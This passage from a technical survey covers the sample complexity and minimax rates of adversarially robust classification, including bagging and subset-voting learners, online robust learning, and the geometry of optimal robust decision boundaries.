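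5. The vote can be wrong under attack only where a is at least ½. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 4c·d/n.

The argument fails for a single run of robust ERM because the worst perturbation for f_S depends on S, so it cannot be part of a rule fixed in advance.

A real learner has only one sample, so it resamples from that instead of drawing fresh samples. If we draw n − 1 times with replacement from n examples, any particular example is missing from the resample with probability at least 1/e. Robust ERM can be wrong only on a missing example, so leaving that example out of the sample raises the chance of an error there by at most a factor of e. The leave-one-out errors of the vote are therefore at most a constant times d. This also proves the 2022 conjecture. Varying t turns the bound on expected error into one that holds with high probability.

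### Why the vote needs so many members

The number of examples no longer includes the factor d*, but the number of times the learner must run robust ERM now does. Even so, bagging needs far fewer runs than the 2019 learner, which needed up to about n^d. Bagging can also train its voters in parallel, whereas boosting must train them one after another.

In ordinary learning, a majority vote over three classifiers is enough for the optimal rate. Montasser proves that in robust learning, no fixed number of robust ERM runs is enough for every class if the learner can access the class only through the classifiers those runs return. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner limited to d* − 1 runs can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3. For d = 10, 2,046 runs may not be enough, however large the sample is.

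The proof uses a class in which each relevant point has a main label and a list of at most B = 2^d − 1 exceptional classifiers, which give the opposite label. Every such list occurs, and d* equals 2B + 1. Suppose robust ERM has returned at most 2B different classifiers. Split them into two groups, G and G′, of at most B each. Some point u has main label +1 and exceptions G, and some point v has main label −1 and exceptions G′. The classifiers in G label both points −1 and those in G′ label both +1, so none of the returned classifiers distinguishes u from v.

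The class is so large that the target classifier is probably not among those returned. The target answers +1 at u and −1 at v. In the test data, the adversary can usually turn a positive input into u and a negative one into v. Because a random shuffling of the points hides which is u and which is v, the learner is wrong about half the time, whatever labels it gives them. 2B + 1 classifiers cannot be split into two groups of at most B.

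The lower bound applies to worst-case classes. Bagging needs few voters for linear classifiers because d* is of the same order as d. Each run of robust ERM may still be a hard optimization problem, which adversarial training solves only approximately.

### At most 60d errors

A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave an independent proof of the realizable bound, using a simpler form of resampling. The learner keeps each training example with probability ½ and runs robust ERM on the examples it keeps. The exact version takes a majority vote of the classifiers trained on all 2ⁿ subsets of the sample.

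Suppose some member of the class classifies n examples without robust error. For each example, the subsets of the other n − 1 examples vote on its label. The vote fails under attack if it is wrong at some perturbation of the example. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove, by counting subsets, that this happens for at most 60d of the n examples.

1. Half of all subsets omit a given example. If the vote fails on that example, at least half of the classifiers from these subsets are wrong at its witness. At least a quarter of all subsets therefore produce a classifier that is wrong there, and the average subset produces one that is wrong at q/4 or more of the witnesses.
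2. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more witnesses. With a smaller share, the average would be below q/4 even if each of these classifiers were wrong at every witness.
3. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, provided q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ/(16·(eq/d)^d) subsets.
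4. Robust ERM is right at every perturbation of every example it trains on. All the subsets that produce this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so.
5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d, which is false for every q of at least 60d.

For example, at d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. The inequality fails sooner for larger d. At d = 10, it rules out more than about 350 errors, instead of 600.

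The expected robust error of the vote on a new example is thus at most 60d/n, where n is the sample size plus one for the new example. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one has an explicit constant. For d = 10, a sample of 60,000 guarantees an expected robust error of at most 1%. Voting over all subsets is impossible in practice, but voting over about d* random subsets, up to a logarithmic term, again approximates the full vote well enough.

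By the same counting argument, a proper learner can replace the vote if there is a number k such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection dissent. The learner can then output this classifier, and on the order of (k·d·ln k + ln(1/δ))/τ examples are enough. The class with flaws has no such k, because a vote over all its classifiers is +1 at every point with at most one dissenter, yet every classifier in the class has flaws.

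### When no member of the class is perfect

The preprints differ most in the agnostic setting. Montasser uses a general reduction to the realizable case, which gives an excess over the lowest robust error in the class of order √( (d·ln²n + ln(1/δ))/n ). Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithm. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, their learner's robust error is at most

R* + C · [ √( R*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ]

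with probability at least 1 − δ, for some constant C. At R* = 0 this becomes the realizable bound, and for larger R* it requires at most on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/τ² examples. A small R* helps a great deal. Ignoring constants and the confidence term, d = 10 and τ = 1% require 100,000 examples in the worst case, but only about 6,000 when R* is 5%.

A simple majority vote can double the error, because it can fail on an attacked example when only half of its voters do. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead take the share of voters that answer +1, average it over votes from samples of different sizes, and choose the best threshold for this share on a separate third of the data. A random threshold between 0 and 1 fails on an example with probability equal to the largest share of wrong votes that the adversary can find. Some fixed threshold must do at least as well as the average over random thresholds.

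No learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets, because the case N(x) = {x} is ordinary learning, where matching lower bounds hold. Robust learning can be much easier for particular perturbation sets, such as when the adversary may replace x with any input. The graph dimension from 2022 captures such cases but is hard to calculate. Hanneke and Shaeiri state that it is still an open question whether a simpler dimension could replace it.

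### Tolerance and finite perturbation sets

Earlier work reduced the sample size by studying an easier problem, tolerant learning, in which the adversary has radius ε but the learner is compared with the lowest robust error in the class at the larger radius (1 + γ)ε. For inputs with D coordinates, the best previous bound in the realizable setting was of order d·( ln d + D·ln(1 + 1/γ) )/τ, apart from the confidence term and other logarithms. With 3,072 coordinates and a benchmark radius twice the adversary's (γ = 1), the term containing D alone multiplies d by about 2,100. Montasser points out that bagging needs only about d/τ examples and no tolerance. Tolerance can still allow simpler learners that are almost proper, but Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2025 result that fully proper learning can remain impossible even with tolerance and d = 1.

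If every perturbation set contains at most k points, robust ERM works with about d·ln(k)/τ examples, up to further logarithmic factors. The ln k factor arises because, in the class with flaws, each perturbation set must contain a separate flaw for a constant fraction of the classifiers, and the number of classifiers grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With k points per set, the construction therefore covers only about ln k inputs. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid this factor, whereas bagging removes it.

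### Learning without a distribution

Online learning does not assume that examples come from a fixed distribution. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a version in which an adversary shows the learner a perturbed input x′ in each round. The learner predicts a label, and the adversary then reveals an original input x that could have been perturbed into x′, along with its label. In the realizable setting, some member of the class must be robustly correct on all the revealed examples.

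The fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee equals the depth of the deepest tree that meets two conditions. Each node has two inputs with a shared perturbation, one for each label, and for every path from the root, some classifier in the class is robustly correct along that path. The adversary can force that many mistakes by walking down the tree and always revealing the label the learner did not predict. Conversely, the learner can track the classifiers that are still possible and predict so that each mistake reduces the depth of the deepest remaining tree by at least one.

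If we replace the two inputs at each node by their shared perturbation, we get the kind of tree that determines the number of mistakes in ordinary online learning. Robustness therefore never raises this number. But the robust and ordinary numbers of mistakes can both be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. For thresholds on a line, the adversary can show a point x′ in the middle of the range where the threshold may still lie. If the learner answers +1, the adversary reveals x′ − ε with label −1, and if it answers −1, the adversary reveals x′ + ε with label +1. Half of the range remains after either answer, so the adversary can force mistakes forever.

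Ashkezari extends the mistake bound to more than two labels. In the agnostic case with two labels, the learner's mistakes over T rounds exceed the robust errors of the best member of the class by at most about √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the depth of the deepest tree. If the learner knows only that the true perturbation sets belong to a finite family, the bound grows with the logarithm of the family's size.

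### Why Gaussian classes still need more data

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning in the distribution-free PAC setting, where each task is measured on its own hardest distribution. This is compatible with the Gaussian lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which shows that robust learning can need more samples than ordinary learning on the same distribution.

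Linear classifiers with 10¹⁰ coordinates have a VC dimension of 10¹⁰, so at τ = 1% the PAC bounds require about 10¹² examples, with or without an adversary. The Gaussian model of the same dimension requires far fewer. One example gives an ordinary error of about 1%, and the best robust learner needs about 425 examples.

By contrast, the distributions that make ordinary learning hard put most of the probability on one of d shattered points and divide a small remainder, proportional to τ, among the others. The learner can't infer one point's label from the labels of the rest, so it has to see most of the rare points, which takes about d/τ examples. For these distributions, an adversary can increase the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

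Like the Gaussian result, the PAC bounds do not explain why adversarially trained networks have higher robust error on new images than on training images. With 50,000 training images, the bound 60d/n is below 100% only if the VC dimension d is at most 833, but networks with millions of weights typically have VC dimensions in the millions. However, robust ERM fails on a specially constructed class, which shows that such a gap can come from choosing a single classifier rather than from a lack of data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote over adversarially trained networks would narrow the gap on images, but they report no experiments.

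## 2021 to 2026: minimax rates for smooth distributions

The distribution-free bounds compare a learner with the best member of a fixed class on the hardest possible distribution. Statisticians often drop the fixed class and assume that the probability of a label changes gradually with the input. They then compare the learner's error with the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on unperturbed inputs.

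### Smooth label probabilities

Let η(x) be the probability that an input x with D coordinates has label 1. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 where η(x) is at least ½ and 0 elsewhere. Two numbers describe how hard this classifier is to learn.

The smoothness β limits how quickly η can change. For β up to 1, the condition is |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖^β for some constant L, so β = 1 means a bounded slope. Larger values also restrict the derivatives of η. For any β, a polynomial can approximate η in a box of side h with an error of order h^β.

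The margin exponent α limits how many inputs are nearly ambiguous:

P( |η(X) − ½| ≤ t ) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

With C = 1, up to 10% of inputs can have a label probability within 0.01 of ½ if α = 0.5, but only up to 1% if α = 1. Giving x the less likely label raises the ordinary error at x by |2η(x) − 1|, so mistakes on nearly ambiguous inputs add little to the ordinary error.

### An attack that ignores the learned classifier

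Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, found the minimax rate when each test input moves a distance ε in a random direction. (The published version appeared in 2021.) The excess over the Bayes error is of the order of the larger of

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+D)) and ε^(β(1+α)).

The term with n is the usual rate without perturbations. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the k closest training examples, attains the combined rate. For β = 1, α = 0.5, D = 2 and 10,000 examples, perturbations smaller than about 0.1 do not change the order of the error. Adding the same noise to the training inputs did not help at small radii.

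Xing and colleagues also consider a deliberate attack, which moves x to the point in its ε-ball where the other label is most likely under η. When perturbations dominate the error, the added error is again of order ε² for a smooth η that crosses ½ at a steady slope. According to their formulas, the attack adds 2D times as much error as a random perturbation.

This attack is still weaker than the one in the definition of robust error. It depends on the true η rather than the learned classifier, so it does not target small regions where the classifier errs. It also does not depend on the label that was drawn. An input with η = ½ has a 50% chance of error with or without this attack, whereas a worst-case adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing the label.

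For example, let x be uniform on [0, 1] with η(x) = x, and let the classifier switch its prediction at x = ½. The Bayes error is 25%. At ε = 0.01, the fixed attack adds 2ε² to the error, or 0.02 percentage points, while the worst-case adversary adds ε + ε², or 1.01 points.

### Splitting the excess error

The 2026 paper on nonparametric classification by Zhang and colleagues gives the minimax rate for the worst-case adversary with ℓ2 perturbations. It starts from a sharper version of the inequality between robust error, ordinary error and instability. With both excesses measured from the Bayes error,

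½ · (ordinary excess + instability) ≤ excess robust error ≤ ordinary excess + instability.

The lower bound does not follow from the earlier inequality, because subtracting the Bayes error could make the robust side much smaller than the other side. The proof handles one input x at a time, with Δ = |η(x) − ½|.

1. If the classifier is stable at x, the adversary changes nothing. Robust and ordinary excess are both 2Δ if the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier at x, and both 0 otherwise.
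2. If it is unstable at x, the adversary succeeds whatever the label is. The Bayes error at x is ½ − Δ, so the robust excess is ½ + Δ.
3. In the unstable case, instability contributes 1 and ordinary excess contributes either 0 or 2Δ. Since Δ is at most ½, the robust excess ½ + Δ always lies between half of this sum and the whole of it.

In the example with η(x) = x, the ordinary excess is zero and the instability is 2%, so the excess robust error must lie between 1% and 2%. Its value of 1.01% is close to the lower limit because the two labels are almost equally likely at the unstable inputs.

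### Erase a thin region or pay for its boundary

Suppose η depends on a single coordinate and crosses ½ within some interval. On one part of the interval, of length h, it is above ½ by about h^β, and on another part of the same length it is below ½ by as much. A classifier has two options:

- It can give the same answer on the whole interval. It is then wrong on one of the two parts, at a cost of about h · h^β = h^(β+1) in ordinary excess.
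- It can keep both answers. Somewhere in the interval it then has a boundary, and the inputs within ε of that boundary add at least a constant times ε to its instability.

Each interval therefore adds at least the smaller of h^(β+1) and ε to the error, up to a constant. The two are equal at h = ε^(1/(β+1)), so the narrowest regions worth keeping have this width.

The margin condition limits how many such intervals can exist. On M of them, which together have a length of about M·h, η stays within about h^β of ½. This length can be at most of order h^(αβ), so M is at most of order h^(αβ−1). If αβ < 1, many intervals fit, and the total cost is

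M·ε ≈ ε^( β(1+α)/(β+1) ).

If αβ > 1, Zhang and colleagues use a single crossing, which adds error of order ε. At αβ = 1 with β > 1, they place one crossing at each of the scales 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. About ln(1/ε) of these are wide enough to add ε each, for a total of order ε·ln(1/ε). For β ≤ 1, the margin condition rules out this construction, and the added error is again of order ε.

### The matching rate

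The full rate is a sum of two terms:

excess robust error ≈ n^( −β(1+α)/(2β+D) ) + perturbation term,

where the perturbation term is the total cost just derived. The theorem requires an input density on the unit cube that stays between two positive constants, and it restricts the combinations of α and β. It also allows a different smoothness in each coordinate. The statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean of these values, and the perturbation term on the smallest one.

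For β = 1, α = 0.5, D = 2, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the terms are, before constants,

10,000^(−0.375) ≈ 0.032 and 0.01^0.75 ≈ 0.032.

A hundred times as many examples would lower the statistical term to 0.006. If η had smoothness 3 in one of the two coordinates, the statistical term would fall to 0.016. Neither change would affect the perturbation term. Even a learner who knows the distribution exactly cannot avoid that term in the worst case, because it comes from the gap between the Bayes error and the optimal robust error.

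Because of the fractional power, small perturbations increase the error more than one might expect. In this example, reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the term only by a factor of 32. Once αβ exceeds 1, the term is proportional to ε.

A simple classifier attains the rate. It divides the cube into boxes of side h, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box by least squares, and predicts 1 wherever the polynomial is at least ½. Standard theory bounds its ordinary excess risk. To bound its instability, Zhang and colleagues show that its decision boundary lies mostly in boxes where η comes close to ½, and the margin condition limits the number of such boxes. A polynomial of fixed degree can cross ½ only a few times along any line within a box, which limits the amount of boundary in each one.

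Larger boxes create less decision boundary but approximate η less accurately. The best side length is the larger of n^(−1/(2β+D)) and ε^(1/(β+1)), up to a constant. In the example both are 0.1, which gives 100 boxes with about 100 examples each. The boxes are ten times as wide as the perturbation radius because the classifier has to smooth away regions where a separate label would add more error near the boundary than it would remove inside.

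Regression, which predicts a continuous quantity, needs less smoothing than classification. According to *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024), an adversary adds to the ordinary rate only the largest change that a perturbation can cause in the true function. A small error in the estimated function stays small in regression, but in classification it can create a new decision boundary.

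### Choosing the boxes from data

The best side lengths depend on the smoothness of η, which the learner does not know. The adaptive method sets aside about n/ln n examples, fits one classifier for each box shape whose sides are chosen from 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to ε, and keeps the classifier with the fewest robust errors on those examples. With 10,000 examples, two coordinates and ε = 0.01, it compares 49 shapes on 1,086 examples.

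This method attains the minimax rate with no extra logarithmic factor, except in the borderline case where α times the mean smoothness equals D. The learner must know ε in advance. The practical version, ALPHA, repeats the procedure on several random splits and takes a majority vote.

In simulations with 400 examples, choosing the box size by robust rather than ordinary validation error lowered robust error, and the reduction grew with ε. Ordinary error rose only slightly. For a function that was rough in one coordinate and linear in the other, letting the box's two side lengths differ helped at small radii but made little difference at large ones.

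The group also compared ALPHA with two nearest-neighbour methods and two kinds of adversarially trained neural network on 569 breast tumours, each described by three measurements scaled between 0 and 1. All methods were trained for a radius of 0.08. Averaged over radii from 0 to 0.08, ALPHA's error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for the networks and 8.9% and 9.6% for the nearest-neighbour methods. The advantage over the networks is small, and people normally use neural networks on data with far more than three measurements.

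### The price of ordinary accuracy

How much robustness does a learner lose if it must also keep its ordinary excess below some budget b? For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, the perturbation term depends on b as follows:

- If b is below ε^(β(1+α)), the term is ε^(αβ).
- If b is between ε^(β(1+α)) and ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), the term is ε · b^( −(1−αβ)/(β(1+α)) ).
- If b is larger, the budget has no effect on the rate.

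For β = 1, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Budget for ordinary excess | Perturbation term |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

A tight limit on ordinary excess error forces the classifier to keep regions much narrower than 0.1, which adds robust error near all of their boundaries. This conflict between ordinary and robust error arises only when the learner has enough data to meet the limit. In two dimensions, an ordinary excess error of 0.001 takes about 100 million examples, so with 10,000 examples there is no conflict at this radius.

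When a conflict arises, it can be mild. In one dimension, with the same α and β and ε = 1/√n, requiring the best ordinary rate multiplies the excess robust error by about n^(1/24), which is less than 2 for a million examples. The conflict is far more severe in the Gaussian model with one strong and many weak features.

Zhang and colleagues checked the shape of this curve on simulated data with 3,000 examples and two thin regions that a classifier could keep or erase. As the budget grew, robust error stayed level, then fell, then levelled off again.

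### How far the optimal boundary moves

Geometers study the same problem through the decision boundary. Let A be the region where a classifier answers 1. The classifier's robust error is its ordinary error plus the probability of two strips: class-0 inputs outside A but within ε of it, and class-1 inputs inside A but within ε of its edge. For small ε, this probability is about ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the inputs. Bungert and co-workers called the exact quantity a nonlocal perimeter and used it to prove that optimal robust classifiers exist. Minimizing robust error is therefore the same as minimizing ordinary error plus a perimeter penalty. If several classifiers tie for the lowest ordinary error, the optimal robust classifiers approach the one with the smallest perimeter as ε shrinks.

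García Trillos and Murray derived the condition that a smooth optimal boundary must satisfy, and from it equations for how the boundary moves as ε grows. Write ρ₁ and ρ₀ for the densities of inputs with label 1 and label 0, ν for the direction pointing straight out of A, and κᵢ for the D − 1 curvatures of the boundary at x. Then

ρ₁(x − εν) · ∏(1 − κᵢε) = ρ₀(x + εν) · ∏(1 + κᵢε).

Moving the boundary outwards slightly protects some class-1 inputs at depth ε inside A and exposes some class-0 inputs at distance ε outside. At the optimum the two effects balance. For a flat boundary the products are 1, and the condition gives the threshold of 1.10 in the earlier example of two unequal Gaussian classes. Where A bulges outwards, the outer strip is larger than the inner one, so bulges tend to shrink.

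*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the Hausdorff distance between the optimal robust region and the Bayes region within a bounded part of the space. This is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other. The distance is at most of order √ε if the Bayes boundary can have corners, and at most of order ε if it is smooth. Both bounds assume that the difference between ρ₁ and ρ₀ grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The previous bound, of order ε^(1/(D+2)), barely shrinks with ε when the dimension D is large.

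The proof cuts a ball of radius r out of A. If A extends a distance s beyond the Bayes boundary, the proof places the ball near the furthest point.

1. Class 0 is more common there by at least a constant times s, so removing the ball from A protects more class-0 inputs than it gives up class-1 inputs.
2. The cut also exposes class-1 inputs in a shell of thickness 2ε around the ball. Relative to the ball, the shell has a volume of about 2Dε/r.
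3. If s is larger than a constant times Dε/r, the cut lowers the robust error, and A was not optimal.
4. Near a corner, the ball must fit into the part that sticks out, so r is about s/2 and s can be at most of order √(Dε). Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, and s can be at most of order Dε.

Two examples suggest that the powers of ε cannot be improved. Rounding off a right-angled corner at radius r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces adversarial error by about ε·r but adds about r³ in ordinary error. The best r is therefore of order √ε. When the Bayes region is a disc, shrinking its radius by s reduces adversarial error by 2πεs and adds about πs² in ordinary error, so the best s is ε. Both calculations use an approximate energy and are not full proofs.

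For a smooth boundary, this result suggests that the conflict with ordinary accuracy is negligible, because moving the boundary by order ε, through inputs that are almost ambiguous, raises ordinary error only by order ε². The minimax theory is less favourable because its worst-case distribution changes with ε and has regions just thin enough that erasing them lowers robust error. Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let ε shrink, and their constants depend on that distribution. Once ε is small enough, a region of any fixed width is worth keeping.

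They also prove both bounds for the labelling, of any complexity, that has the fewest robust errors on a finite sample. The sample must have a point in almost every ball of radius about ε² for smooth boundaries, or ε^1.5 for boundaries with corners. Some such density is necessary because if the examples are more than 2ε apart, the best labelling reproduces every noisy label.

### Learning a small boundary efficiently

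The box classifier needs many examples in each box, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Another line of work has the weaker goal of finding a classifier that does about as well as the best one with a small boundary, in time polynomial in D for any fixed accuracy.

The standard algorithm for learning linear classifiers from noisy labels fits a polynomial to the labels and thresholds it. The resulting classifier can be accurate but very unstable, even though the linear classifiers it is measured against are stable. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates flips whenever a single coordinate changes sign. With standard Gaussian inputs, a perturbation of size ε = 0.01 can change its label on 55% of inputs, compared with at most 0.8% for a linear classifier.

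Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, solve this problem for a broad family of bell-shaped distributions. Their algorithm restricts the polynomial so that random noise rarely changes the predicted label, then flips the label of any point for which more than 80% of random nearby points get the other label. With high probability, the resulting classifier's ordinary error exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most order τ, and its instability is at most order ε + τ. Its robust error therefore exceeds the best linear classifier's ordinary error by at most order ε + τ.

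This repair fails for some classifiers with small boundaries. If the true region is a thin band between two parallel planes, all of its points look isolated, and flipping their labels erases the band. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a method for Gaussian inputs that covers every classifier whose instability is at most Kε at every radius ε. K is a constant for linear classifiers and balls, of order √(ln m) for intersections of m half-spaces, and of order D^(1/4) for convex sets.

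Ideally, the method would penalize a polynomial for how much it can change within distance ε of each input, but computing that change exactly is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead give the polynomial an extra coordinate a and require it to grow along a at least as fast as it can change in any direction of x. If Q(x, a) satisfies this everywhere, then for every x′ within ε of x,

Q(x, −ε) ≤ Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, ε).

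The gap between the outer values is easy to compute and limits how much the prediction Q(x, 0) can change. The actual algorithm enforces the condition only approximately and then smooths the polynomial. Finally, it combines several thresholds into one classifier whose ordinary error is at most τ above the best in the class and whose instability is of order Kε. According to the paper, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra coordinate.

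### The effect of high dimension

For β = 1 and α = 0.5, the perturbation term at ε = 0.01 is 0.032 in every dimension, apart from constants. The statistical term behaves very differently:

| Coordinates | Statistical term with 10,000 examples | Examples needed to reach 0.032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 784 | 0.98 | 10⁷⁸⁶ |

For inputs the size of an MNIST image, the statistical term dominates at every radius below about 0.98, so the theory gives almost no information about the effect of an attack. The rate deteriorates as D grows unless the smoothness grows in proportion. Images also violate the assumption that the density is positive throughout the cube. If they lie near a surface of much lower dimension, the true rate may be far better, but the theorem does not cover that case.

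The geometric bounds keep the same powers of ε as the dimension D increases, but their constants grow because of curvature. For example, if A is a ball of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the boundary condition requires class 1 to be about 21,600 times as dense just inside the ball as class 0 is just outside. With finite samples, the smooth case needs more than ε^(−2D) examples, or more than 10²⁰ when D = 10 and ε = 0.1.

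The running time of the polynomial methods is not exponential in D, but it is still enormous. Learning linear classifiers to accuracy τ takes D^(1/τ²) steps, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. With 784 coordinates and τ = 10%, that is about 10²⁸⁹ steps. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, suggest that the exponent is close to the best possible for classes with small boundaries, even without the robustness requirement.
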